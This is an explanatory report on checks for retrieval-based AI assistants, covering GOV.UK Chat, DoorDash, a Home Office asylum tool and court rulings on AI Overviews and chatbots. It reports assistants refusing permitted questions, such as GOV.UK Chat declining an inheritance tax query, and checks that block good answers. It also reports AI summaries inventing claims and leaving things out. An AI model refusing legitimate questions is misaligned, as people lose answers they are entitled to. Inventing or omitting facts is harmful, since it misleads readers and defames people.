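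In a test by the consumer group Which?, the assistant explained how landlords pay tax on rent but did not mention Making Tax Digital, new reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the assistant described them in detail, with thresholds and dates. The guidance was in the corpus, so the omission probably came from what the search returned for the broader question or from what the model included in its answer.

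### Why checking delays the first word

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text bit by bit as the language model produces it, which makes the wait feel shorter. Users liked streaming when GDS tried it with them, but adopting it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails. The check on drafts needs a finished draft, and by the time a streamed answer is finished, the user has read most of it.

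Some invented timings show the options. Suppose that searching takes 2 seconds, writing 6 and checking 2:

| Design | First words appear after | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then show it | 10 seconds | The user gives up waiting |
| Stream at once and check at the end | About 2 seconds | The user reads a bad answer before the app removes it |
| Write in four parts and check each before showing it | 5.5 seconds | Each check judges a part without what comes after it |

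Checking in parts looks like a good compromise, though it would require four checks instead of one and would handle the winter fuel answer badly. A checker that receives only the opening "No" must either pass a sentence that is misleading on its own or block an answer whose next sentences would have added the condition. Streaming makes this worse because readers would briefly see the unconditional "No" on its own.

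An operator could ask the model to put conditions first, as in "If your total income is £35,000 or less, you can keep the payment." That would help with any of the three designs. The operator could also stream only the answers to low-risk questions, such as those about opening hours, and hold the rest until the check is complete.

### What one imperfect check withholds

The Leiden detector, the Llama-2-13B model that found hallucinated answers in RAGTruth, caught 78.5% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Suppose that a service drafts 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are faulty, and blocks everything that such a detector flags:

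| | Faulty drafts | Good drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 785 | 900 | 1,685 |
| Shown | 215 | 8,100 | 8,315 |

The share of faulty answers among those shown falls from 10% to 2.6%. But about 17% of users get no answer, and more than half of them would have received a good one.

The bargain gets worse as the underlying system gets better. If p is the share of drafts that are faulty, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate, then

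good answers withheld per faulty answer blocked = f(1 − p) / (r · p)

| Faulty drafts | Answers withheld | Faulty among those shown | Good answers withheld per faulty one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 16.9% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 6.2 |

The last column also helps show when blocking makes sense. At a 2% fault rate, it does so only if a faulty answer does more than about six times as much harm as a good answer does good. An operator who upgrades the model should therefore reconsider the check's threshold, because a setting that suited the old model may now block mostly good answers.

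The calculation also assumes that the detector can recognise every kind of fault, but a support check can't recognise omissions. Suppose half of the 1,000 faulty answers are only incomplete, and the detector flags 10% of these, as it does with good answers. It then blocks about 443 faulty answers, and 6.4% of the answers shown are still faulty. Many of GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers were partial, so the council shouldn't expect a support check alone to do much better than this.

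Instead of blocking a flagged answer, the system can repair it, search again or pass the question to a person. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 1,685 flagged drafts, they would need about 140 hours. That is expensive, but it is far less work than answering all 10,000 questions by hand.

### Several checks in a row

False positives add up when any one of several checks can block an answer. If n independent checks each wrongly block a share f of good answers, together they block

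1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Three checks that each wrongly block 3% of good answers would together block 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%, or nearly 790 of the 9,000 good answers above. To keep the total at 3%, each check could wrongly block only about 1%.

Real checks are rarely independent, because an unusual turn of phrase that confuses one language model may well confuse the next. If all three checks always blocked the same good answers, together they would block only 3% of good answers, and if they never overlapped, they would block 9%. Overlap therefore reduces the number of good answers lost, but checks that make the same false alarms often miss the same faulty answers too, in which case the second and third add little protection. An operator can measure the overlap by running every check on the same few thousand drafts, including those an earlier check has already blocked, and counting how many good and faulty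 drafts each check blocks that the others do not.

### Good questions that get no answer

GDS has reported that 12% of in-scope questions went unanswered, but not how many of those the assistant could have answered. Some had no answer in the guidance, and others were too vague. The router or a guardrail may have blocked the rest unnecessarily.

The tester at Which? met this problem when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, a common question from the magazine's readers. The assistant replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, she was told that the response did not meet the content guidelines because it might be unclear, misleading or amount to professional advice. She rephrased the question as suggested, asking how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, but still got no answer.

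The router seems to have caused the early refusals, and the check on drafts the third, although only GDS could confirm this from its logs. The question does resemble a request for advice, but GOV.UK has a page explaining the tax-free allowance and the rules on gifts, and linking to it would not have been giving advice. GDS intended the router to offer people a constructive way forward when it can't fulfil a request, but it didn't do so here.

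One tester's experience says nothing about how often this happens. The rate to measure is

needless refusals / questions that the corpus could answer

This is harder to measure than the accuracy of published answers, because users rarely complain about an answer they never saw. GDS is well placed to measure it because the system stores questions, answers and the individual model responses for 12 months. Reviewers could take a random sample of refused questions, search the guidance themselves and grade any draft that the final check withheld. The council could do the same with 200 refusals in a few days.

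A cautious operator can also withhold a whole function. Which? explains that GOV.UK Chat does not offer translation because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. This avoids translation errors, but it leaves people who struggle with English without an answer they can use. A refusal rate based on the questions people ask would not include people who never tried to ask one.

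### A cheap check before an expensive one

The delivery company DoorDash faced the same costs with a support assistant for its drivers, whom it calls Dashers. The help articles were all in English, but many drivers preferred other languages. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises the driver's problem, finds similar past cases and writes a reply from the articles that solved them. The team first tried checking the replies with a sophisticated guardrail model, but it was too slow and too expensive.

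They replaced it with a two-stage check. First, a cheap program compares the reply's wording and meaning with segments of the article. If they are close enough, the system sends the reply. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the reply is supported by the article, fits the conversation and follows company policy. If the reply fails, the system can try again, which makes the driver wait longer, or transfer the driver to a human agent.

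In this design, the system blocks an answer only if both stages object, which is the reverse of the three checks in a row. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cheap stage flags 90% of faulty answers and 20% of good ones, and that the language model flags 90% of the faulty answers it receives and 10% of the good ones. For the same 10,000 drafts:

| | Language model checks everything | Cheap stage first |
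|---|---|---|
| Drafts that wait for the language model | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| Faulty answers blocked | 900 | 810 |
| Good answers blocked | 900 | 180 |

The two-stage system misses 90 more faulty answers but wrongly blocks 720 fewer good ones, and most users don't have to wait for the slow check. In practice, the good answers that fail the first stage are probably unusual, so the language model may wrongly block more than 10% of them.

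The serious weakness is that an answer that passes the first stage is not checked again, and similarity is a poor test for small errors. "The council deducts £10" and "The council deducts £15" are nearly identical by that measure, as are "you must apply within 30 days" and "you need not apply within 30 days". An operator could reduce the risk by sending every answer that contains an amount, a date or a negation to the second stage, but this would lose some of the time saved.

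Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They give neither the starting rates nor the number of good replies blocked, so readers can't tell whether the reductions justified blocking those replies.

DoorDash has since moved much of the effort to before release. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to simulate customers, including their frustration and follow-up questions, based on real transcripts. Other models judge the conversations, each answering one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot followed the policy. The team compares these answers with human labels until the two agree closely enough. Developers can run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes.

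Reviewers of conversations from early launches noticed that the chatbot received too much raw data about each case and misread it. The DoorDash team added a layer that condenses the records into a structured summary, tried dozens of versions in the simulator, and cut hallucinations in the simulations by 90%. They say the improvement carried over to real conversations. The simulated figure alone would be weak evidence, because the team built its test scenarios from known failures and tuned the system against them, so the later trial with real customers matters more. The approach is attractive to operators because fixing a fault before release doesn't make users wait or withhold answers from them. It can't prevent faults that nobody thought to simulate, so DoorDash keeps monitoring live conversations with the same judges.

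### When the reader is the only check

Staff at the Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, use a tool called Asylum Policy Search to find out about conditions in the countries that claimants have fled. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes a RAG system, an assistant that finds and summarises information from the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to requests for country information. EIN, an information service on immigration law, describes the tool the same way, based on the Home Office's evaluation of its pilot.

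All asylum decision-makers have had access to the tool since July 2025. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o and that there is no quality check on the text it generates. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, so it has a reason to present the tool in a bad light, but its sources are ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom of information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that no published government document names the model, so that detail depends on the group's account.

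According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in response that trained caseworkers make the decisions and AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The department also said it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Both accounts can be true, because a department can monitor a tool's overall performance without checking each answer before a caseworker relies on it.

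Nobody has published an error rate for Asylum Policy Search in use. Illingworth makes clear that a widely reported figure, 45 failures in 203 checked summaries, is for a separate Home Office tool that summarises interviews. Open Rights Group notes that 5% of caseworkers in the pilot lacked confidence in the policy tool's accuracy. That measures users' trust, which could be high even if the tool often left things out.

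Expert readers can catch some mistakes, but omissions are much harder for them to notice. A caseworker who knows a country well would notice a wrong capital or a claim that contradicts last month's note. But suppose a country note states that the police usually protect members of a religious minority, except in two provinces. If the summary leaves out the exception, it still reads well, and a caseworker deciding the claim of someone from one of those provinces has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, even though the exception could decide the case.

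The caseworker would have to take time to open the note and find them. According to EIN, the pilot found that the tool saved 37 minutes per case in searching for policy information and did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. It is not known how much of that saving would remain after careful checking. If reading the relevant passages took ten minutes, the saving would fall to 27 minutes. The Home Office could make checking quicker by displaying those passages next to the summary.

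## Who is responsible when a source-based answer is wrong?

A caseworker can at least check the summary against the country note, but a company may not find out that an AI search summary describes it as fraudulent until customers have gone elsewhere. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews generated claims that two related Munich publishers were running scams, and the publishers went to court.

The accusations appeared when someone searched for the German word for "scam" together with Verlagshaus24, an online shop run by one of the publishers. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices, trapped people in subscriptions and often changed its name. It also advised readers on resisting payment demands. Six days later, another search produced similar claims. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning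 that was about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own

Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on May 28 to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (case 26 O 869/26).

The case depended on the distinction in German law between direct and indirect infringers, which Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* A direct infringer is responsible for its own statements. A search engine that lists other people's pages is normally an indirect infringer, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was still only a search engine, automatically displaying information from other websites, and that the publishers' complaint had not shown an obvious violation. It also pointed to bad reviews from the publishers' customers.

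The court disagreed, partly because the overview reworded and rearranged the material and contained judgments about it, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. More importantly, the overview contained statements that were in none of the search results, such as the link between the publishers and the dubious company. The court held Google responsible for these statements because Google built the system and controls its algorithms.

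A support check could have caught the invented link, but passing one would not have been a complete defence. Some of the other accusations, such as failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, may have come from online reviews. The court banned those too, holding that Google had to prove damaging factual claims true and that reviews by unknown users were not proof.

A 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice gives ordinary search results more protection. The court reasoned that a search engine can't check every page before listing it, and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to overviews, because Google can compare its own text with the pages behind it, and people can find those pages without a summary. The publishers also had nobody else to sue over the invented link, because the law firm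 had never made that claim.

Comparing texts can be hard, even for judges. The court rejected one request on the grounds that neither overview accused the publisher of selling subscriptions by dubious means. But the first overview, reproduced in the official German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026), ends by warning of a known scheme that sells subscriptions this way. The judges may have read the warning as describing the scheme and not the publisher, or they may have overlooked it.

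### Do warnings protect the operator?

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that a statement isn't acceptable just because readers could disprove it with more research. Publishers are similarly liable for a misleading front page, since some people read nothing else. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone considered it unreliable and had to check every link.

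The judgment does not settle whether a clear warning would help, because the court found that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, by the law firm TCI Law, notes that overviews now end with a small grey notice that they may include mistakes, and that the judgment does not show whether the notice was there in January. The firm doubts that this notice is enough but suggests that a prominent one at the top might help.

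If every answer carries the same general warning, readers can't tell which claims to doubt. A specific notice, such as "none of the linked pages mentions this company", would be much more useful, but a system that can detect an unsupported claim should usually remove it.

### An interim order, and a different result in Berlin

The Munich order is a preliminary injunction, which means the court acted quickly on limited evidence and full proceedings may still follow. The court awarded no damages. Google announced in June that it would appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors, not the basic way overviews display web content.

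Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin decided in Google's favour (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected to AI summaries that named cheaper imitations of its brands. The court held that Google neither steered the content of the summaries nor presented it as its own commercial communication.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. The two outcomes are compatible, though. The Berlin judges applied trademark law, under which a company infringes a trademark only if it uses it in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also repeated comparisons that websites had made, while the worst claims in Munich had no source. But the courts seem to disagree about how much control Google has over the text, and a higher court may have to resolve that.

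### When the right rule is one click away

The best-known earlier case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and involved a much smaller sum. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel.

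Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and later asked for the discount. Air Canada refused, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

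Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it is not known whether it retrieved documents or used a language model. The conversation took place in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The decision is still relevant to RAG because it held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's wrong answer even though the answer linked to the right page. The council's assistant would make the same mistake if it promised a refund after six weeks and linked to the page with the 30-day deadline.

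A more recent case probably did involve RAG. A German cosmetic clinic's chatbot told a user that its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The clinic said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own web pages and similar texts, and had stored them in a vector database, the usual way to store embeddings. None of those texts contained the error.

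On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible anyway. It reasoned that patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the clinic should have prepared for the question before launch. It also rejected the argument that people know to check a chatbot's answers, and said many people trust machines more than they trust other people. The clinic can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

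DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for chatbots' statements, which would make a company responsible however careful it had been. That goes further than *Moffatt*, in which the tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care. The tribunal had no evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so it is unclear how much care would have been enough.

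### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act mostly requires operators of general information assistants to be open about their use of AI. Under Article 50, the provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text so that software can recognise it. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

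The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, so operators should confirm their deadline in the latest text of the Act. The Act also requires accuracy and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits. The Commission also proposed postponing those requirements.

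An answer can meet every duty in Article 50 and still be false. The Munich court held that the Act did not govern the publishers' claim, because the Act's complaints procedure exists alongside the remedies in national law. Grünecker argues that a voluntary EU code on labelling AI content supports the Berlin approach, since it does not treat providers as having authored everything their systems write. The code is weak support, because rules about labelling text don't have to settle who is liable for it.

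According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable.

### Records that show what happened

An operator can't reconstruct a disputed answer by asking the question again. LG Berlin II notes that Google's system writes a new text for every search, so it may not produce the same answer twice. In Munich, the publishers used emailed copies and a printout to show what the overviews had contained, and the court questioned whether Google could dispute this just by saying it didn't know.

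The council would need to save these records when the assistant answers:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The question, the time and the answer as displayed, with links and notices | What the resident read, and whether a warning was visible |
| The retrieved passages and the version of each page | Whether the mistake was already in the source |
| The versions of the model, prompt and search settings | Whether a later change caused or fixed the problem |
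| The result and threshold of each check | Whether a check missed the claim or never ran |

Suppose a resident complains that the assistant promised a refund six weeks after a move. The council checks its records and finds that the refund page contained the deadline that day, but in a passage the retriever did not pick. The council should therefore change how the software splits or searches the page, because rewriting the page would not help. It can't tell from the records, though, which of the retrieved passages the model relied on.

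Detailed logs also contain personal data, so the council shouldn't keep them forever. GOV.UK Chat keeps its records for 12 months, but the *Moffatt* decision came 15 months after the conversation. Moffatt had asked for the refund within a week, so an operator could delete most logs on schedule and preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone complains. Logs can also be used against the operator, for example to show that staff ignored a failed check, but they may be its best evidence that it took care.

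### Stopping a repeat

In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a complaint by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar overview. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

A later version of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that there was therefore no risk of the claims being repeated. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop and its algorithms could produce the claims again.

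The court did not need to decide whether an operator should have to check a statement only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained, but it rejected limiting the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than whose statement it was. At the council, any employee who receives a complaint should be able to pass it on, and someone should have the authority to block the disputed statement while staff compare it with the sources.

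After the block, staff need to fix the cause and test the question in several wordings. Even if 150 independent attempts produce no error, the true error rate could still be about 2% (3 divided by 150, the approximation used for jailbreaks). At that rate, if 1,000 residents ask the question, as many as 20 could get the wrong answer.

A fixed rule gives more certainty but can block good answers. After the complaint, the German clinic switched off its chatbot, configured it to answer neutrally when questions mentioned specialist titles, and added a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. These changes stopped the false claim. But the clinic's website had also advertised doctors who held such titles, so the filter could withhold a true answer about them. A rule tied to the two directors' names would be narrower, although it might miss a reply that referred to them only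 as "both doctors".

In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) recommends a broader set of controls after the Hamm ruling, including topic filters, monitoring, spot checks and a way to pass difficult questions to a person.

### Better answers or fewer?

Supporters of liability can argue that the operator is in the best position to prevent mistakes. It chooses the model, can check whether the sources support each answer, and can correct a fault for everyone at once, whereas each reader can check only their own answer. If wrong answers cost the operator nothing, it has less reason to pay for checks and corrections.

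The opposing worry is that operators will protect themselves by making their AI say less. TCI points out that Google could avoid most such lawsuits by stopping its AI from saying anything negative about companies or people. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was phishing would then get no useful answer. Grünecker also fears overly restrictive moderation.

Both arguments follow from the k / (k + 1) threshold for answering, where k compares the harm of a wrong answer with the good of a correct one. An operator that considers only its own interests will count only the share a of the harm that it pays for and the share b of the benefit that it receives. Its threshold is

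ak / (ak + b)

Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good (k = 4). Users are then best served if the system answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct. Suppose also that the operator receives 25% of the benefit, for example through advertising. If the operator pays for only 5% of the harm, its own best threshold is 44%, and it will give too many unreliable answers. If it pays for all of the harm, its threshold is 94%, and it will withhold many answers that users would be better off having. The figures are invented, but they show why liability can improve a careless service and still make a careful one too cautious.

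The operator could also make its answers more reliable, which the calculation leaves out. A rule based on reasonable care encourages this, because an operator that can show good testing and quick corrections has a defence. An order like the one in Munich applies however careful the operator was. But it requires the operator to stop making particular statements, not to pay for past harm, so it creates less pressure to withhold other answers.

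In the Munich case, the overview that appeared after the complaint was more useful than no overview, because it told readers that they might be confusing two companies. One example can't show how operators will usually respond. Stopping the assistant from answering questions about refunds may not remove the council's risk, because residents will telephone instead, and the council may also be responsible if its staff give them the wrong deadline.
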